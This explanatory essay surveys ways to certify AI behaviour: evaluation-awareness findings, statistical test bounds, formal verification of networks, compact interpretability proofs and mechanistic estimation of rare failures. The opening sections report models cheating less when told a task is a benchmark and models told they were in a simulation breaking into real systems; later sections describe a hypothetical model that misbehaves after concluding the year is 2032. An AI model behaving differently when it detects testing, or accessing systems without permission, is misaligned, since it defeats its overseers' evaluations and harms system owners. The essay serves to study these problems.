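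Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, recognized when it was being tested. An automated investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioral tests, and a judge scored them for this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These scores are another model's judgments, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

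*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the line and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a certificate based on runs with the line would understate the cheating in runs without it by a factor of about five.

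Models that believe they are being tested do not always behave better. In the four incidents of unauthorized access, Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

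Sampling from real use would remove the mismatch between testing and deployment, provided the model can't detect which of its responses people will check. But any failures in the sample would be real, so this method suits only tasks where a failure does limited damage.

### Where statistical certificates work well

Statistical certificates suit tasks that recur often, where people can check the results and no single error is a disaster. Many useful tasks fit this description. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes only 300 tests, and a business can often tolerate a known error rate of 1%.

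*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes such a task, turning written police accounts of road crashes into database entries. The researchers compared models with human labels on 400 accounts and used Clopper-Pearson intervals for some results. If a model miscoded 20 of 400 independently chosen accounts, the 95% interval for its error rate would be 3.1% to 7.6%. An agency could allow for such errors in its crash statistics and keep checking random samples of new accounts to see whether the rate had changed.

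Deferral works similarly when a person handles the questions the model declines. The certificate limits errors among the answers the model gives, and the agency or company can set that limit according to how serious a mistake would be.

For some tasks, the check can be reliable enough that the distribution of inputs doesn't matter. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives the example of checking whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, with entries of 0 or 1 and arithmetic modulo 2. The check compares A(Bv) with Cv for a random vector v of 0s and 1s. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most ½. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million. This holds for every wrong product, including one chosen by an adversary who doesn't know the random vectors in advance.

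Nobody has a check like this for harmful text. As Wadhwa and colleagues note, every evaluation has to use a computable substitute for harmfulness, such as a list of forbidden words or a classifier's score.

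## What does it cost to prove something about one network's weights?

A deductive proof from the network's weights can rule out failures on every input it covers, including a one-in-a-billion failure that a sampled test can miss. Such a proof can take an enormous amount of computation, and how much depends on whether it can handle many inputs at once.

### Following ranges through a network

A network with two units is enough to show the main technique, which is called bound propagation. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let the units compute

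a = max(0, x)  and  b = max(0, 2x − 1)

The output z = a − b rises from 0 to ½ as x goes from 0 to ½, and then falls back to 0. Suppose the specification is that z never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest proof attempt tracks the range of each value. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so z lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too weak. Reaching the upper limit requires a = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and b = 0, which happens only when x is at most ½. No input meets both conditions, but the separate ranges don't show this.

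A better method bounds a and b with formulas in x instead of ranges. Since x is never negative, a equals x, and b is never below the line s(2x − 1) for any s between 0 and 1. So z ≤ x − s(2x − 1). With s = ½, the right side equals ½ for every x, which proves the specification. With s = 0 or s = 1, the bound is 1 again, so the proof depends on which line the verifier chooses.

When no choice of lines is good enough, the verifier can split the problem. If x is at most ½, then b = 0 and z = x. If x is at least ½, then z = 1 − x. The output is at most ½ in both cases, and these bounds are exact because each unit is now either on or off throughout. But every undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits a case only when its bounds are too loose to settle it.

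### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The idea is to turn logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle 3-SAT gives a list of clauses, such as "p or not q or r", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r)

outputs 0 if this clause holds and 1 if it fails. Adding up one such unit per clause counts the failures. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but the two-unit network above detects these, because its output is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that proves that no input makes all these outputs zero has therefore proved that the puzzle has no solution.

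So a verifier that ran in time polynomial in the size of the network could also solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. One bad input is enough to show that a network violates its specification, but proving that no bad input exists may require checking a vast number of cases.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. One set of problems encoded 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, as ReLU networks, and four of the programs solved all 100.

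### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The contest's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them on a cloud machine with one graphics processor. It proved that the network met the specification in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. It combines the methods described above, tuning the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent and splitting where necessary. The table gives its results on five sets of problems.

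| Networks | Weights | Inputs covered by one proof | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states of a system with 2 to 6 variables | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to one small photograph | 123 | 0 | 77 |
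| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Slight changes to one photograph | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixels of one photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three programs settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN often needed only a second or two.

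The VGG-16 results show that the number of weights is not the main obstacle. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. When an image can change only slightly, most units stay on or stay off, so the proof has few separate cases to check. Proofs about the whole input space, in contrast, are for systems with a handful of inputs.

Image classifiers also lack a specification for the whole input space, because no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers instead prove local robustness around individual photographs that a person has labeled. Each photograph needs its own proof, and that proof guarantees nothing directly about photographs nobody has checked.

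Statistics can extend proofs about individual test images to new images. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. For one CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct for 66.0% of 10,000 test images and stayed correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the range in each color value. By the simple test-set bound, the same holds for at least 64.8% of new images from the same distribution, with 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of test images, because the proofs cover every allowed change to each one.

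Such training reduces accuracy. This network classifies 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with about 94% for an ordinary one. When the allowed change is 8/255, the corresponding network's accuracy falls to 57.2%, and the share of images with a proof falls to 35.5%. The proofs also require substantial computation. Of 60,000 attempted proofs for six such networks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, and these alone took about 35 days of running time.

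Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than their size suggests because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The two in the contest have two or three layers and are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems undecided. But the designers had removed the problems that a basic verifier could solve easily, so the difference looks larger than it is.

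A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, taking about one second each. Ladner and colleagues credit it with a full score, but the score is weak evidence that the proofs are right. The designers of the problem set had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier. On other problems, ACT gave ten answers that the organizers counted as incorrect.

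The contest's closest thing to a test of text safety was a set of 1,080 problems on small classifiers with about 4,000 weights. One recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The task in each problem is to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer at every point in a box that contains several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found a violation in the other 662. Some of the violations may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

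### Can one trust the verifier?

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 contestants returned at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN returned one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round the result of every operation. Even a deductive certificate can therefore be about a slightly idealized proxy for the network that runs. The difference matters only when an output is very close to the limit in the specification, but counterexamples are often found there.

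One remedy for bugs in a verifier is to have it write out its proof so that a simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The contest does not yet require written proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### Proving accuracy over every possible input

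To prove something about a network's overall accuracy, one can try to understand the algorithm it carries out. Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out that algorithm from the weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this understanding makes proofs shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs.

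The models find the largest number in a simple way. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a score and weights the number in proportion to the exponential of that score. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, so 50 gets 3.4 times as much weight as 49 and about 480 times as much as 45. The head then raises each number's output score according to its weight, so the model nearly always outputs the largest number.

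Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a calculation and a theorem that, for any weights, the calculation returns a number no greater than the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular model gives a certificate for that model. They measured proof length by counting the calculation's arithmetic operations, because the theorem is short in comparison.

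| Proof strategy | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic: check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic: check only pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without a correction for shared numbers | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with a crude bound on one small component | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The brute-force proof uses no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy. But each additional number in the sequence would multiply the work by more than 64. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many sequences.

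The cubic proof uses the structure of attention. A wrong answer beats the right one only if a certain sum, with one term for each number in the sequence, is positive. When the largest number and the last number are fixed, two places remain. If a wrong answer loses when both places hold 12, and also when both hold 30, it must lose when one holds 12 and the other 30. (The order of the numbers has a small effect, for which the proof assumes the worst case.) Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five points.

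The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. At this scale, that reduces the computation by only another factor of 16, but the reduction would grow with the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens has 127 trillion combinations of three tokens and only 2.5 billion of two.

A random test would give a tighter guarantee of average accuracy than any of these proofs except brute force. Eight errors on 10,000 random sequences would certify an accuracy of at least 99.8% with 95% confidence. If each sequence took as many operations as in the brute-force proof, the test would take about 2³⁶ operations, far fewer than brute force but far more than the cubic proof. Besides requiring less computation, the shorter proofs count only sequences on which the model is certain to be right. Even so, the cubic proof allows for about 60 times as many errors as the models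 make, so it could not rule out rare failures.

### How small errors become a vacuous bound

All of the shorter proofs rely on pessimization, which means assuming the worst about whatever the proof does not analyze. Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation less strictly, by setting the unexplained part of the network to zero or to its average and measuring whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position, the average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. A proof that doesn't check every input cannot rely on such a measurement, so it has to assume that the unexplained part takes the values that would do the most damage.

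Finding the worst case for each part of a calculation separately can make the guarantee much weaker than necessary when two parts depend on the same number. The proof may use one value of that number for the first part and another for the second. The range calculation made this mistake with the two-unit network. Gross and colleagues noticed that some parts depend almost entirely on the shared number. They moved the average of such a part into the other calculation and took the worst case only over the small remainder. This raised the certified accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations, as the third and second rows from the bottom of the table show.

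Errors also compound when a proof approximates several matrices separately. The attention scores form a 64 by 64 table, which is the product of several weight matrices. One simple pattern, "larger numbers get higher scores", describes this table almost perfectly and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. To save the work of multiplying the matrices, one can first look for a simple pattern in each matrix. The part of each matrix that its pattern misses is small, but without knowing how these parts combine, the proof has to allow for them reinforcing each other at every step. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

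As a rough example, suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 leftover terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they all have the same sign, the total can reach 10. If their signs are random, the total is typically at most about 0.3, which is 32 times smaller. A proof that overestimated the error by a factor of 32 at each of ten layers would overestimate the final error by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. In those cases, the only way to prove that they don't would be to do the full calculation. They suggest that it may be necessary to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

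### Is this the same looseness as in uniform convergence?

Pessimized proofs are loose because they have to hold for the worst behavior of components that actually behave well. Uniform convergence bounds were loose for a similar reason, since they had to hold for the worst model in a class. The spectral-norm bounds are even more similar to pessimized proofs, because both assume that errors grow as much as possible at every layer.

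The two problems differ in whether more computation can fix them. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, uniform convergence fails even for the smallest usable class of models, and more computing power would not help. A compact proof concerns one network whose weights are all known. Its bound is loose because the proof skips some computation, and doing that computation removes the looseness. Brute force gives the exact answer if there is enough computing power to run it.

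Arora and colleagues obtained better generalization bounds by measuring, on the training images, how strongly each layer of a network suppresses noise. A statistical bound can use such measurements, but a deductive proof has to derive the noise suppression from the weights, because a sample doesn't establish how the network treats the remaining inputs.

Compact proofs also require a complete description of the inputs. That description takes one line if the inputs are four numbers drawn uniformly at random, but nobody can write down the distribution of requests to a chatbot. A test-set bound requires only a sample from that distribution.

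### How far the follow-up work has scaled

Later researchers have applied compact proofs to more intricate algorithms, but not to large models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine two permutations, for instance two ways of reordering five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs, which a computer could check in an instant. That is far fewer than in the task of finding the largest of four numbers. The proofs were meant to judge explanations, on the principle that a more complete explanation should yield a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

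That principle is useful because explanations of networks can be plausible and wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts how two earlier teams studied networks trained on this task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. The paper compares four approaches to interpretability and describes compact proofs as a promising one. A vague explanation of a network will not produce a good bound, even if it sounds convincing.

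Other work has produced nonvacuous proofs for a transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this progress and then tries to automate the first step, finding the explanation that a proof needs. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's internal state as a combination of a few features. As of June 2026 the researchers did not have a formal proof, partly because they did not yet understand what the attention head copies. Gross and colleagues had also been unable to shorten that part of their proofs.

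### What AI-written proofs change

With AI, long formal proofs take far less time and human labor to write. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

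Verification software also takes less work to write than it used to. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 contest, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect answers. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh.

But hard problems remained hard with Vibecheck. α,β-CROWN took about 18 minutes on each of three VGG-16 properties. Vibecheck proved one of them in almost the same time and failed on the other two. A verifier still has to be run, and how long that takes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

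The same division applies to compact proofs. AI can take over proving the theorem, which is ordinary mathematics and holds for any weights. The calculation is longer and has to be repeated for every new network. For a large model, even the statement to be proved is huge. The 15,000 pages of the classification contain perhaps 45 million characters. A model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 14 billion bytes, or about 300 times as much. Daggitt (2026), a computer scientist who works on verifying programs that contain neural networks, warns that just writing down a network may crash a proof assistant, the software that checks formal proofs.

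Size alone would not rule out a short proof. Fermat's Last Theorem covers infinitely many numbers, and its proof is finite because the numbers share a structure that mathematicians had spent centuries uncovering. In both formalization projects, the agents also started from a human proof. No such proof exists for a trained network. Daggitt (2025) says proofs about networks are infeasible in a proof assistant for two reasons, the networks' size and their lack of meaningful subcomponents.

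Where a network does have structure, cheap AI labor could help a great deal. The correction for shared numbers came from an insight about the model, and it doubled the certified accuracy without adding computation. Gross and colleagues devised their strategies for one task and one layer. AI agents could look for thousands of such insights in a larger network, and most of them could be bad because a computer could check each resulting bound.

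How much this would achieve depends on what remains unexplained once all the structure has been found. If the remaining errors cancel for no particular reason, even a better mathematician, human or AI, can't shorten the proof. One could instead train networks to leave less unexplained, as Kaulen did for small image classifiers, but this made them considerably less accurate. AI agents could also search for ways to do this that lose less accuracy, but nobody has yet shown how much a language model would lose.

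## Can estimates without proof do better?

A compact proof has to assume the worst about every part of a network it skips, and these assumptions can compound into a vacuous bound. One alternative is to assume that the skipped parts behave typically, so that small errors mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center wants to predict a network's average behavior this way, deducing it from the weights rather than extrapolating from sampled runs. It calls such a prediction a mechanistic estimate, and nobody has proved that these estimates are correct.

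### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a common habit in mathematics. Someone who knows the averages of X and Y, but nothing about how the two are related, can guess that

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

They call this default guess the presumption of independence. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/ln²N, or one in 85 near 10,000. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many twin primes, a conjecture no one had proved when the paper appeared.

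Such an estimate can be revised. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 makes it less likely to be prime, because x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. But a revision can also overturn an estimate. The presumption of independence gives probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, but one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

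A heuristic argument is a deduction that uses this presumption wherever information is missing. Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a set of heuristic arguments and return a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator would always give an estimate. They listed six properties a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and an irrelevant argument shouldn't change its answer. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

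They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because some make it worse. With twin primes, someone who notices only that x + 2 is odd will double the original estimate. The correct change is a 30% increase, so the doubled estimate is further off than the original.

### Estimating what sampling would never find

The Alignment Research Center's main application is low probability estimation, or estimating how likely an event is when it is too rare to show up in a feasible number of runs. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a detector counts an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we can tell from the structure of the network and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately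 takes about 3 million runs, while seeing all three conditions at once would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

Such rare events matter mainly because a change in the inputs can make them common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge news from 2032 well enough to fool it, but they could randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name. An estimator might then use the model's weights to find that the bad behavior starts when three internal checks all succeed, even if nobody has an input that passes all three. Developers could train the model to lower the estimated probability of the bad behavior.

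### A test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried a simple version of this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model predicting a particular token as most likely. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words, and drew each token independently. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs.

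Their method based on independence records the model's final internal state on each run and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Sorting lets the method count, without checking each one, how many synthetic states would produce the target token.

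The main alternative was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, samples from those, and corrects for how much less common they are in the original distribution. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best.

One weakness of the independence method is that uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. The two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius 1 are uncorrelated, and each is above 0.8 about 20% of the time. If they were independent, both would be above 0.8 about 4% of the time, but this never happens, because the point would lie outside the circle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the method mainly errs in this direction, overestimating the probability of rare events, and proposes a different method based on sampling.

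Importance sampling also works on larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* changes a model's internal activity so that harmful answers to a given prompt become more common, samples from the changed model, and reweights the results. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. But importance sampling has to produce examples of the event, so it would probably miss the 2032 behavior if no search could find a convincing input. The center therefore kept working on estimates from the weights, but moved to simpler networks.

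### The matching sampling principle

The center's research now focuses on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that anything one can estimate by running a network on random inputs can be estimated at least as well from its weights, with the same amount of computation, given a short explanation of the network's structure.

In symbols, let M be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε

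time of G(θ, π, c, ε) ≤ O( time of one run of M / ε² )

E_c[ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ]

The right-hand sides are the compute and the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. If G had to estimate only one number, π could contain that number. The context prevents this because it is chosen at random after π is fixed, and a short π can't hold the answers for every context. People don't need to be able to read π, which may be as long and as incomprehensible as the weights.

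G must also be mechanistic. The center has not formally defined this, but the main idea is that G may not assume the inputs it has checked are representative of the rest. Suppose π contains no reason to expect an average output other than zero, and G checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. G should then estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would estimate it as 1. If the network does output 1 on every input, π has to contain the reason.

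The argument for the principle is that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit looks as though it should output 1 on half of its inputs but actually does so on 49%. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that two parts of the circuit use the same input bit. π can then include this fact, and G can correct for it. Or it might be that only ten input bits matter, so G can check all 1,024 combinations. This argument makes the principle plausible but doesn't prove it.

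An explanation that exists but that nobody can find would be useless. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm T has a matching explaining algorithm E, which sees the same random choices and builds π while T builds the network. E's running time must be at most proportional to T's:

Time(E) ≤ O( Time(T) )

The accuracy requirement then averages over training runs as well as contexts. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining the network takes twice as long as training alone, which the center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

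Even if the principle is true, it does not by itself give useful estimates of rare events. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, and an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p². This meets the accuracy requirement whenever p is below about ε², which is when the event is too rare for sampling to detect. The center therefore also relies on its expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

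### Carrying cumulants through a random network

In May 2026 the center published its strongest result so far, which is about networks with random weights, as they are before training. These networks have no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network when its inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers.)

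For a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. In a wide random network, each unit in the next layer sums many such outputs, so its input is also close to Gaussian and a similar calculation works. But the small departures from a Gaussian accumulate over the layers, so the method has to track them.

It does this with cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation carries them through the network up to some maximum order K:

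1. Start with the inputs, which have variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.

2. At each weight matrix, update the cumulants with an exact formula. The means are multiplied by the matrix once, the covariances twice, and so on.

3. At each layer of ReLUs, replace the ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it well for a Gaussian input with the estimated mean and variance. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the outputs, and drop those above order K.

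4. At the end of the network, report the means.

Dropping the higher orders extends the presumption of independence, because it treats any relationship the method hasn't tracked as absent. Christiano and colleagues proposed the basic procedure in 2022. The new paper's error analysis showed that cumulants that repeat a unit need separate treatment, because they don't shrink with network width. Without this and one other adjustment, the error stops falling as the network gets wider.

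For networks of width n and any fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that the method reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²). Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the method is faster by a factor of n. The theorem requires polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, and ε² must be at most of order 1/n² and no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. For larger errors, they prove only that the method matches sampling.

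The case K = 2 shows where the factor of n comes from. Multiplying the covariances by a weight matrix takes about n³ operations, as many as n runs of the network. The resulting squared error is of order 1/n², and sampling would need about n² runs to match it. At width 256, ignoring constants, the estimate takes as much computation as 256 runs, while sampling needs 65,536 runs.

This proof is about the estimator and doesn't certify any particular network. The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for an individual network can be much worse.

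Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, it was usually 10 to 100 times better, and sometimes more than 100 times. With eight, it was worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order 4.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In networks with four hidden layers, the researchers replaced the last ReLUs with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so that the average output became a probability. The method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around two in a million, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

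They also trained a small network to imitate a random one by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two networks. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Depth, real inputs and running time

The method's guarantees weaken as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, with a constant that depends on K. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

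The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code. The inputs are Gaussian, so their cumulants are trivial to write down, unlike those of real requests to a chatbot.

The Alignment Research Center started a public contest in 2026 to improve the estimates for random networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described a warm-up problem that used networks with eight hidden layers and allowed any method, including sampling. The contest moved to 32 layers in June, with total prizes of more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

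*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry in that phase that scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. The entry ran the same carefully spaced set of inputs through every network, so it was an improved form of sampling rather than a deduction from the weights. It therefore doesn't support the center's expectation that the best methods will avoid sampling entirely.

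### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants are the important ones. Training can make a particular high-order relationship crucial, and the method would drop it. The center hopes that an explanation, updated at each training step, could be used to choose which relationships the estimator keeps. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

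So far, the Alignment Research Center has managed this only for tiny networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The simplest of these has ten weights and handles sequences of two numbers. The researchers worked out from the weights where the network switches between its two answers. This boundary is very close to the correct one, and the gap between them implied an error rate of about one in 13,000, which agreed with testing. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

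For a network with 32 weights, they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The next network they studied closely has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time on sequences of ten numbers. They found that some of its units track the largest number seen so far, but they could not turn such findings into an estimate as good as sampling. They would consider doing so a major breakthrough, even though GPT-2 Small has nearly 300,000 times as many weights as this network.

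Later in 2026, *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) still described explaining these networks as a future milestone. A commenter on the post reported calculating the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights, using private code. The reported figure matches a sampled estimate to six decimal places. An independent sample would typically need more than 100 billion runs to agree that closely, so the calculation probably used the sampled data.

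### What if the estimate misses something?

The main objection to these estimates is that they can be wrong in either direction, whereas a valid upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe may be far too high but is never too low. A mechanistic estimate can be much too low if it overlooks a connection. In the example with three conditions, suppose that one input in a billion triggers all three through a common cause. The true probability is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The 3 million runs used to estimate the separate probabilities would almost certainly not include such an input, so the mistake would not show up in the data.

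The center replies that π has to describe structure such as a common cause inside the network. Christiano argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation, and that neural networks differ only in being more complex. If so, a complete explanation always exists, and an estimator that uses it will account for the connection.

But this doesn't tell anyone whether a particular explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center does not require G to be able to check π, because in the train-and-explain version the accuracy guarantee comes from how E builds explanations. That guarantee would hold on average over training runs, so an occasional network could still get a bad estimate. Someone who received only the finished weights and π would have to trust the process that produced them. Training a model to lower its estimated risk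 could also favor models whose risk the estimator underestimates.

Some connections also lie outside the network. If the three conditions depend on what users type, they may occur together because of how people write, which the weights need not reflect. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former researcher at the center, argues that the center has no clear way to decide which patterns need an explanation. "Obama" often follows "Barack" simply because of what people write about. But an estimator that treated "the model behaves well when asked" as the same kind of fact, needing no explanation, would miss a model that was only pretending.

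Christiano replied in 2026 that the center now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to leave only facts about the data unexplained. The center would prefer the simplest such facts, whereas a claim that the model behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. Hilton conceded in the same discussion that every realistic use for alignment faces the problem of unexplained facts about data.

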